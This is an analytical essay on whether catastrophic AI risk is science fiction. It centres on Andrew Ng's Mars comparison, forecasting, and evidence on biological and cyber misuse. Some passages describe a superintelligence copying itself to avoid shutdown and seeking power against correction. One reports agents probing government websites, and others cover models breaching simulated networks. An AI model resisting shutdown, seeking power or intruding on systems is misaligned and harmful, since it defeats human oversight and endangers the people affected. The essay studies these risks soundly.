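# Is catastrophic AI risk science fiction? The comparison with overpopulation on Mars and its effect on AI policy

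## The comparison with overpopulation on Mars and what it claims

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes, or helps people cause, harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic damage. Laws on the subject set their own thresholds. The most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic harm could come from misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do damage, for example in a cyberattack or in developing a weapon. It could also come from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The best-known loss-of-control scenarios involve superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Catastrophic risk is distinct from present harms, which AI already causes through discrimination,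 fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and unsafe products.

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether the law should deal with catastrophic AI risk at all, and a common argument against doing so is that the risk is science fiction. The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google's AI lab Google Brain and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction to the case for worrying, already used the comparison to represent the sceptics, though it wrongly gave Ng's employer as Facebook.

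### The remark and its later versions

In January 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that asked for research into AI's possible pitfalls. A few weeks later the news site Fusion interviewed Ng as someone who built AI for a living and did not share such fears. The interview is now available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care about them, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now".

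Ng conceded that overpopulation on Mars might one day be a pressing issue, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, though he said he did not know. But he denied that there was a realistic path from the software of 2015 to that outcome. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he pointed to machine translation, where programs had processed nearly every parallel English and Chinese text in existence and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The interviewer had asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, and told readers that Ng's reply was not an answer. Ng considered jobs a bigger worry than evil AI.

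MIT Technology Review's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* instead traces the line to Nvidia's 2015 GPU Technology Conference in San Jose, where Ng said that a race of killer robots might exist in the far future. Nvidia held the conference in March, but Ng had already made the remark in the Fusion interview by 26 February. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), which links to the Fusion article, is dated 27 February, and the interviewer wrote that the conversation took place the day before the article was published.

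That September, Ng gave Fortune (2015) a more technical reason. The AI that worked was supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to map an input to an output, such as a photograph to the name of the object in it. He thought this form of learning was so narrow that talk of killer robots and superintelligence was overblown, and that the field had not yet found the right ideas for the other forms.

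The later versions of the comparison are shorter and sharper. In a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng likened worrying about "evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He also complained that such fears were already leading policy makers to misallocate resources to "a phantom". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he used the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, this time about killer robots, and said he had no objection to committees studying the matter as long as he did not have to sit on one. A year later he told an audience at Stanford's business school that worrying about killer robots was "a little bit like" worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Lynch's (2017)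 write-up of the talk, he also said that hype about evil AI serves to whitewash the more serious problem of job displacement.

In February 2015 Ng was explaining what he did not *work on*, but in the later versions he was talking about what people should not *worry about*. The original claim is much easier to defend, because advice to policy makers needs more support than an account of one man's research priorities. A machine-learning engineer may have nothing to contribute to a problem that other people, or a government office, ought to be looking at, and Ng's remark about committees roughly concedes this.

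### Four claims in one comparison

Readers noticed early that Ng had run several things together. In the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is "unfriendly AI", the forum's name for AI with goals hostile or indifferent to ours), one commenter observed that not knowing how to work productively on a danger is no denial that the danger exists. Another separated the question of how soon it might arrive from what he called the Hollywood question, and noted that neither touched Ng's shortest objection, that he saw no fruitful problem to work on. Across all his versions of 2015 to 2017, Ng makes four claims:

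1. The danger is far off, by hundreds or thousands of years.
2. No known path leads to it from the AI that people build today.
3. Nobody can do anything useful about it now.
4. Attention to it has a cost, because it draws money and concern away from real problems.

Each of these can be true while the other three are false, as examples from outside AI show. Canisters in a nuclear waste store may leak in ten thousand years. That danger is far off, but engineers understand the corrosion and can pick a drier site today, which deprives hardly anyone. In 1982 nobody knew what caused AIDS, but patients were already dying, doctors could trace how it spread and warn people, and the little attention it received took little from other diseases. If astronomers discovered a large comet three weeks before impact, the danger would be near, they could plot the comet's course exactly, and there would be no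 better use for anyone's attention, but no one could deflect it. In 2020 the danger from Covid was present, and doctors knew its cause and could help patients, but treating them led hospitals to postpone cancer screening.

AI researchers also combine the claims in different ways. According to a summary in the forum thread, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, held that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was, and that people should discuss those issues now but not act. Demis Hassabis, founder of the AI company DeepMind, evidently thought some action was already warranted, since he had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at Berkeley, bases his objection almost entirely on the harm such talk can do. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence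 is a science-fiction term and that talking about it is fine in itself but very harmful once it dominates the discourse.

The comparison with Mars supports only part of this argument. Overpopulation there is certainly distant, and nobody could usefully work on it now, because people must first land, settle and multiply. But the path to it is easy to describe, since births would outnumber deaths until the colony ran short of room, air or water. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that no path leads from today's AI to catastrophe. That claim rests on Ng's technical judgement about supervised learning, which later technical evidence can support or overturn. The comparison doesn't support the point about cost either, since nobody is spending money on Martian overcrowding.

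Even on timing and usefulness, the comparison illustrates Ng's view without giving a reason for it. A commenter in the thread complained that Ng had chosen a problem it would be absurd to work on yet, because several other events would have to happen first. The two sides disagree about whether AI catastrophe is that kind of problem. The comparison also assumes that there would be warning. A Martian colony would fill up over generations, giving its inhabitants plenty of time to notice, and Ng's "we'll have to deal with it" assumes that they could. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has replied with his own Mars comparison, in which humanity plans to move there without considering what it will breathe.

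Ng's remarks on timing are hard to reconcile. In the Quora answer he wrote that his field hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning and that nobody could predict when one would come. If so, the absence of a path in 2015 was rather weak evidence that the danger was centuries away, though it was good evidence that nobody knew when it would come.

### Four senses of "speculative"

Critics of rules on catastrophic risk often call the risk speculative, and the word has at least four meanings in this debate.

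It can mean that the event has not happened yet. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data and Society, which studies the social effects of technology, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that a superintelligent AI turning on humanity was "clearly not something that's happened yet". It can mean that the event is far in the future, which was Ng's point about the centuries. It can mean that nobody knows of a cause that would produce the event, which was his point about the missing path. Or it can mean that nobody can put a reliable probability on the event. The philosopher Karina Vold comes close to this last meaning in a passage the magazine quotes, where she writes that speculation about how or when such events might occur is "subjective and not empirically verifiable". Vold herself takes the risk seriously and signed a public warning about extinction from AI.

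A risk can be speculative in one of these senses and not in the others, just as one of Ng's four claims can be true without the rest. A full nuclear exchange between two great powers has never happened and has no reliable probability, but its causes are well understood and it could happen this year. The death of the Sun is billions of years away but almost certain. So a legislator learns very little from hearing only that a risk is "speculative". The legislator would also need to know whether precautions would work and what they would cost, which none of the four meanings covers.

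In December 2023, Ng described the fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* and, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. This is an argument from low probability, which is quite different from saying that the question is too obscure for probabilities.

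### From evil superintelligence to a wider set of dangers

Ng applied the comparison narrowly, to fears of AI "turning evil", "killer robots" and "evil superintelligence", and he often explained his doubts by saying that nobody knew how to make AI sentient. The argument that worries people like Vold does not depend on malice or sentience. MIT Technology Review lists three premises: humans might build a machine that can outsmart them, they might be unable to control it, and it might do things they do not want. Some versions do not assume a very clever machine. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, told the magazine that an AI system could be disastrous because it is broken rather than all-powerful. Misuse requires only a capable tool and a person with bad intentions.

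AI policy has addressed a wider set of risks than evil superintelligence. According to Constantin, the passage on systemic risks from general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act lists lowered barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber capabilities, disinformation and major accidents in critical sectors. It also mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. Most of these risks would remain even if Ng were entirely right about evil superintelligence. Likewise, evidence that AI helps people break into computers is not, without further argument, evidence that AI could end humanity.

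People who warn of catastrophe have themselves sometimes narrowed the wider set of risks to extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", alongside other dangers that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, counted 350 signatories, including Hassabis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, also signed. Hendrycks said the organisers chose "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean many things to many people, though a lot of them were also concerned about other risks. The word made the statement clear, but it also tied a broad set of worries to the outcome that is hardest to show.

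In June 2023 Ng took a softer position, telling MIT Technology Review that he was keeping an open mind and that rapid progress had led scientists to rethink the risks, though he still struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction. His position had hardened again by December, when he made his statement to the Senate forum.

The argument returned to the news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. On the other side, Asianet Newsable listed the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump, who called the fears "a hoax". In July,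 Huang had warned Washington against letting "science fiction" fears drive policy (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). A third group distrusts both sides. Burrell, for example, sees talk of extinction as a way to skim over the harm that AI companies are doing now.

NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that Ng, in a Bloomberg TV interview on 17 September, called the concerns about human extinction "much more science fiction than science". He attributed the new wave of warnings to publicity and a wish to shape regulation. He accepted that AI carries risks, including in cybersecurity, and said the industry should work on "practical engineering problems".

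Ng's argument has changed a good deal since 2015, although Constantin writes that his wording has barely changed since 2023. NDTV's account of the interview mentions neither a timescale of centuries nor the idea that work on the problem would be unproductive. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that a month later in New Delhi, Ng compared controlling AI to the long effort to make aircraft safer, which implies that there is a great deal of useful work to do today. He still maintains that attention to the problem has a downside, and that no failure of control could end in extinction, because "technology just doesn't work that way".

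## Whether catastrophe is too far off to prepare for

When Ng set the problem aside in 2015, he combined two claims, that the danger was centuries away and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. Distance in time is a weak reason to wait on its own, as the example of the nuclear waste store showed. The second claim rests on the point that nobody knows what form a distant technology will take, so early work on its dangers will probably be wasted.

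The economist Robin Hanson makes a good case for waiting in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a book review on his blog Overcoming Bias. Stuart Russell had urged AI researchers in the 2019 book to start on the problem at once, although he expected superintelligence to take about eighty years. Hanson replied that people were very far from knowing even roughly what such systems would look like. AI might, for instance, end up as many small services, none with much reach, and years of work on controlling a single all-powerful machine would then have addressed a problem that never came up. Engineers, he wrote, have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent its particular failures. He compared Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in 1500, when anyone who took it seriously would have had no physics to work with and could have built nothing of use in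 1945. In such cases, Hanson advises collecting general resources and waiting until we know much more.

This is a better argument than Ng's, because it would hold even if the date were uncertain. It also allows a good deal of preparation, since a government's general resources could reasonably include staff who understand AI and the power to get information from developers. The blogger Scott Alexander joked that the two camps held the same position. Sceptics thought that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminaries but that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and believers thought the same with the clauses reversed. Russell quotes the joke in his book, and Alexander repeats it in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. It no longer describes the debate in 2026, when the heads of two leading AI companies want slower development. Hanson did not think it described Russell either,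 because Russell wanted the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. Hanson considered that a huge and expensive change to demand based on a guess.

### Russell's reply and the time that preparation takes

Russell answered Ng directly in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take to prepare as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, the world would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how much time it needed.

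Hanson thought the asteroid comparison made Russell's case look stronger than it was. Astronomers would know the date of impact and the orbit, he argued, whereas Russell was warning that some sort of "thing" would "interact" with humanity in some way, and people would know a lot more about it a decade beforehand. That is a fair criticism of the asteroid as an analogy for AI. But Russell needs the analogy only to show that preparation takes time, and Hanson's criticism does not affect that point.

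In his own Mars comparison, Russell likens AI development to settling Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe. Hardly anyone expects humanity even to try moving billions of people to Mars, but people are already putting huge scientific and technical resources into ever more capable AI systems, with very little thought for what happens if they succeed.

This version corrects a fault in Ng's, since the people building AI are bringing the problem closer and can work on safety as they build it. But it also assumes that researchers can start on safety before they know the design, which Hanson denies. The planners of a Mars colony know that colonists will need breathable air, whichever rocket they choose. Russell believes that AI also has a requirement that holds for any design, because a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective will cause harm however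 its engineers build it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that adequate safeguards take 10 years to build, and that the danger has a 15% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 50% chance of arriving within 25. If work starts now, the safeguards are ready in year 10, and there is a 15% chance that the danger comes first. If people wait 15 years because they think the danger is probably decades off, the safeguards are ready in year 25, and the chance that the danger comes first is 50%.

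People who wait may work faster once they start, because they will understand the technology better. But if the chance of arrival in this example builds up evenly between year 10 and year 25, it reaches about 27% by year 15, so waiting would be worse even if the safeguards then took no time.

Hanson's premise, however, would overturn the result. If nobody can make any progress before year 15, the ten years of work can't begin until then, and starting earlier only wastes money. So the two men disagree mainly about whether the work can usefully begin now. The example leaves out what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. But it does show that if work starts immediately, the remaining risk depends only on the chance of an early arrival, not on the median date. Someone planning safeguards should therefore ask forecasters for their early dates as well as their median ones.

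### What Rutherford's mistake can prove

Experts can also misjudge how soon a technology will arrive. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus set off reactions in others. Detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years.

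The patent that Szilard filed in 1934 did not describe a reaction that could power a bomb, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, although the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013) says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. Szilard's main scheme passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium. It relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed, and at best it would have run at a steady rate, without the growth a bomb needs. He also considered a reaction that would multiply, but his example absorbs energy instead of releasing it. He did not yet know about fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium, which physicists discovered only at the end of 1938. Wellerstein thinks it would have been completely reasonable in 1934 or 1935 to dismiss the patent as too speculative. Yet Szilard did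 not have to catch up when the news of fission came, because he had already thought through much of the problem.

Both sides can find support in Szilard's case. His early thinking was useful, but his early attempt at a precaution failed. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, it is unclear whether he patented the idea in secret to keep it hidden or to alert the military, and the patent did neither. He later had more success, persuading physicists to withhold many sensitive results until Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers then began weapons programmes. Hanson could point out that the precaution that partly worked came later, when Szilard could tell his colleagues which results to withhold. Russell could answer that by then very little time remained to bring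 everyone into the agreement.

Rutherford's mistake shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, and can be overtaken within a day. It therefore undermines any argument that rests only on an eminent person's confidence, including Ng's in 2015. But it doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes, because his remark is famous for being wrong and nobody keeps a list of the eminent dismissals that turned out to be right.

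The interval that matters for preparation is the time from the discovery of fission to the first atomic explosion, about six and a half years, not the famous 24 hours between a denial and an idea. Anyone who needed ten years to build a safeguard against the bomb would have had to start before physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split.

### How the forecasts have moved

Whether AI today is more like nuclear physics in 1500 or in 1939 depends partly on how near the dangerous systems are. Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach particular capabilities, which are easier to define than catastrophes, and the capabilities they choose differ widely.

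Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years was already far from the middle of expert opinion when he gave it. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing in Nautilus, cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, the first in a series by the research group AI Impacts. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the same year, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of them chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not see a threat. Russell had himself chosen that answer. He and Dafoe replied that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

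The shortest prominent forecasts in 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly again, and it said it was somewhat more confident in them. An automated coder would have much narrower abilities than a superintelligence, but it could speed up the research that leads to one.

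In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a crowd estimate of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters. The estimate for the "first general AI system", which has to pass a harder set of tests, was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, expects much slower progress. The institute, which polls the panel regularly, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published with the June 2026 results, reports a median chance of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date was 2050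 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because those dates are conditional, a forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, and a 20% chance of not arriving this century.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A company could replace its programmers years before AI outdid the best tax lawyers and radiologists, so the two forecasts could both be right. But some of the gap is disagreement, since the AI Futures Project expects much faster progress after the automated coder than the median panellist does. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute itself has suggested in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

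### The measured pace

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has produced the best-known measure of that progress. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

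In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The AI Futures Project later estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 160 hours, a working month, in a little over a year.

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest models have reached the edge of what it can measure. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. These horizons are based on tasks that a model fails half the time, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an employee, and success on self-contained software tasks may not carry over to messier work. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model would resist correction, or how much damage it could do if it did.

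The trend is also weaker support for the fastest forecasts than it seems, because the original model behind the AI Futures Project's dates used METR's horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. If the horizons overstate what AI can do at work, that error carries over into the forecast.

The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader series that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put the best score at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since GPT-5 it has risen by about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 to 15 for the whole period since 2024. The index therefore suggests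 that progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, with little sign of further acceleration since.

The measured pace of progress and the forecasts weaken the claim that catastrophe is too far off to prepare for. The institute's median expert, whose forecast is among the slower ones, expects AGI in about 24 years if it arrives this century, which is almost exactly the median in the illustration above. On that forecast, if safeguards take ten years, waiting 15 years would still be a bad plan. On the AI Futures Project's dates, safeguards that take ten years would probably come too late even if work began now. Nobody knows whether safeguards will take ten years, but anyone who wants to wait because of the date has to argue either that preparation will be quick or that even the slow forecasts put AGI much too early.

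Hanson's argument that we don't know what form dangerous AI will take has also weakened since he wrote. He wanted to wait for concrete designs, and companies now deploy AI agents that write code and use tools, so engineers can study how they fail. He also expected people to know a lot more a decade before the danger. If Metaculus's forecasters are right about 2032, that decade began in 2022. The wait he recommended is over for systems that resemble those already in use, though his objection still has some force for superintelligence, which may work quite differently from today's agents.

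### Whether there will be chances to intervene later

Someone can accept all of this and still see no hurry if they think humanity will have many chances to stop before anything terrible happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this "checkpoints" argument from essays and interviews. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several distinct steps. People would have to build it, give it control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. They could decide otherwise at each step, so they could prevent the catastrophe.

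The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips until machines ran the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out, and then turn off its computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he meant misuse.

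Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after, and have little confidence in the later ones. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and break into military networks without anyone granting it access. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, and could copy itself elsewhere beforehand or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

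This reply is right that if a system outperforms humans at nearly everything intellectual, a plan that relies on outwitting it is a bad one. But superior intellect does not by definition end the system's dependence on the physical world. A machine with a fortune on the stock market would still need people to mine copper and run chip factories, and Richards and colleagues' point about the automated economy holds to that extent. People might do this work without knowing whom they were working for, though, so the dependence gives them a chance to intervene only if they can see what is going on. The later checkpoints are much more useful against AI that falls well short of superintelligence, since it may leave traces and make mistakes.

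Swoboda and colleagues find the decision whether to build superintelligence more promising, but think it faces two obstacles. First, people would need to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, which is hard because new abilities have appeared in models unexpectedly and methods for explaining a model's inner workings can give plausible but false answers. Second, those who did recognise the danger would need to get everyone to stop, despite commercial pressure to play the danger down. As evidence, the paper cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. No leading AI company joined it, and companies went on to build more powerful models.

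The letter is a weak test, however. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the institute that wrote the letter. More importantly, companies that refused to pause over models they considered safe might behave differently if they saw a danger themselves. There is now some evidence that they can. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). The pause worked as a checkpoint of a sort, but it came only after the agents had misbehaved, and it bound no other company.

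Even at its best, the checkpoints argument is a poor reason to delay preparation. To stop at a checkpoint, people need a test that can detect the danger, someone with the authority to act on the result, and some assurance that competitors will stop too. Each of these takes years to set up, and governments can start work on all of them without knowing what a superintelligence would look like.

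## Whether there is a known route from today's AI to catastrophe

Testing for a danger requires some idea of how it would come about. Ng's second claim in 2015 was that no known path led from the AI of the time to catastrophe, and critics who call the risk speculative often mean the same thing. The evidence for such a path is different for misuse and for loss of control. Misuse only requires AI to make a familiar kind of attack easier. Loss of control has to start in the system itself, and nobody has seen the full sequence of events that would end in a catastrophe.

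### Misuse in biology

People have made biological weapons before, so the cause of such harm is known. How much AI would help someone who lacks the skill is still an open question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published evidence on this in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet.

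Carrying out such a plan also takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of how much AI helps with that work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

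The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI gave no detectable advantage. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

That is reassuring, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

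The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate steps into one project, none of which the trial required. The trial's result is compatible with AISI's fivefold figure, because AISI measured written plans. AISI also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but that alone doesn't show that they succeed more often than novices without one.

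### Misuse in cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. AISI builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

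Nobody was defending those networks, and they lacked many ordinary protections. AISI then built a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

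AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The network was small, with automated protection but no security staff, real users or cloud services. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

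How reassuring the safeguards are depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI reported in July 2026 that the gap between these models and the best closed ones on cyber tasks had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the closed models' most recent jumps in ability. If they do, attackers will have similar abilities without the safeguards.

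Breaking into a company's network is still a long way from catastrophe. To cause mass death or very large economic damage, an attacker would have to reach critical systems, keep control of them while people fought back, and do harm that nobody could quickly repair. In 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine without modern AI, and engineers restored it within hours. A catastrophe from misuse is speculative in that it has not happened and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, but the route to it is known. How far AI would take an attacker along that route remains uncertain.

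### The argument from misaligned power-seeking

For loss of control, the most developed account of a route is the argument from misaligned power-seeking. In its simplest form it has four premises:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Gaining resources and resisting correction help with almost any goal, so some of these systems will do both.
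4. People will fail to stop them.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a longer version of the argument in 2022, with six premises about the period up to 2070. He argued that there would be strong incentives to deploy such systems, and that it would be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use. His fourth premise is that their power-seeking would cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth and sixth are that humanity would permanently lose control and that this would be an existential catastrophe. The case for a law against very large economic damage therefore depends only on the first four premises.

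In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) assessed how well the evidence of the time supported the second and third of the simple premises, and called the overall picture "concerning but inconclusive". The review is a useful baseline but a sympathetic one, since Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk and no sceptics. Several of them said that experiments on existing systems contributed little to their concern. One thought the best objection from "really smart people" was that the evidence was more speculative than what governments normally use to judge expensive policies.

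### Whether capable systems will pursue goals

In 2023 Hadshar found little evidence that AI systems pursued goals persistently, but there is much more now. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. The models received only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, tested them and built tools as they went. Whether or not a model "wants" anything, this is the behaviour the first premise describes, at least for a goal that somebody has set and over a couple of days. We can infer from the trend that such systems will pursue goals for months and in messier surroundings, but it remains a conjecture that they will outperform humans at nearly everything.

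The information-systems scholar Mohamed El Louadi thinks the argument fails before it reaches catastrophe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two well-known warnings, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes their argument in three steps, in which an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence that turns out to be lethally misaligned. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

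El Louadi replies that in sixty years nobody has observed this. Experiments in self-improvement have produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers came up with every major design advance of 2023 to 2025. Performance has risen smoothly with computing power. Progress has also become more expensive. He estimates that annual research spending grew from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

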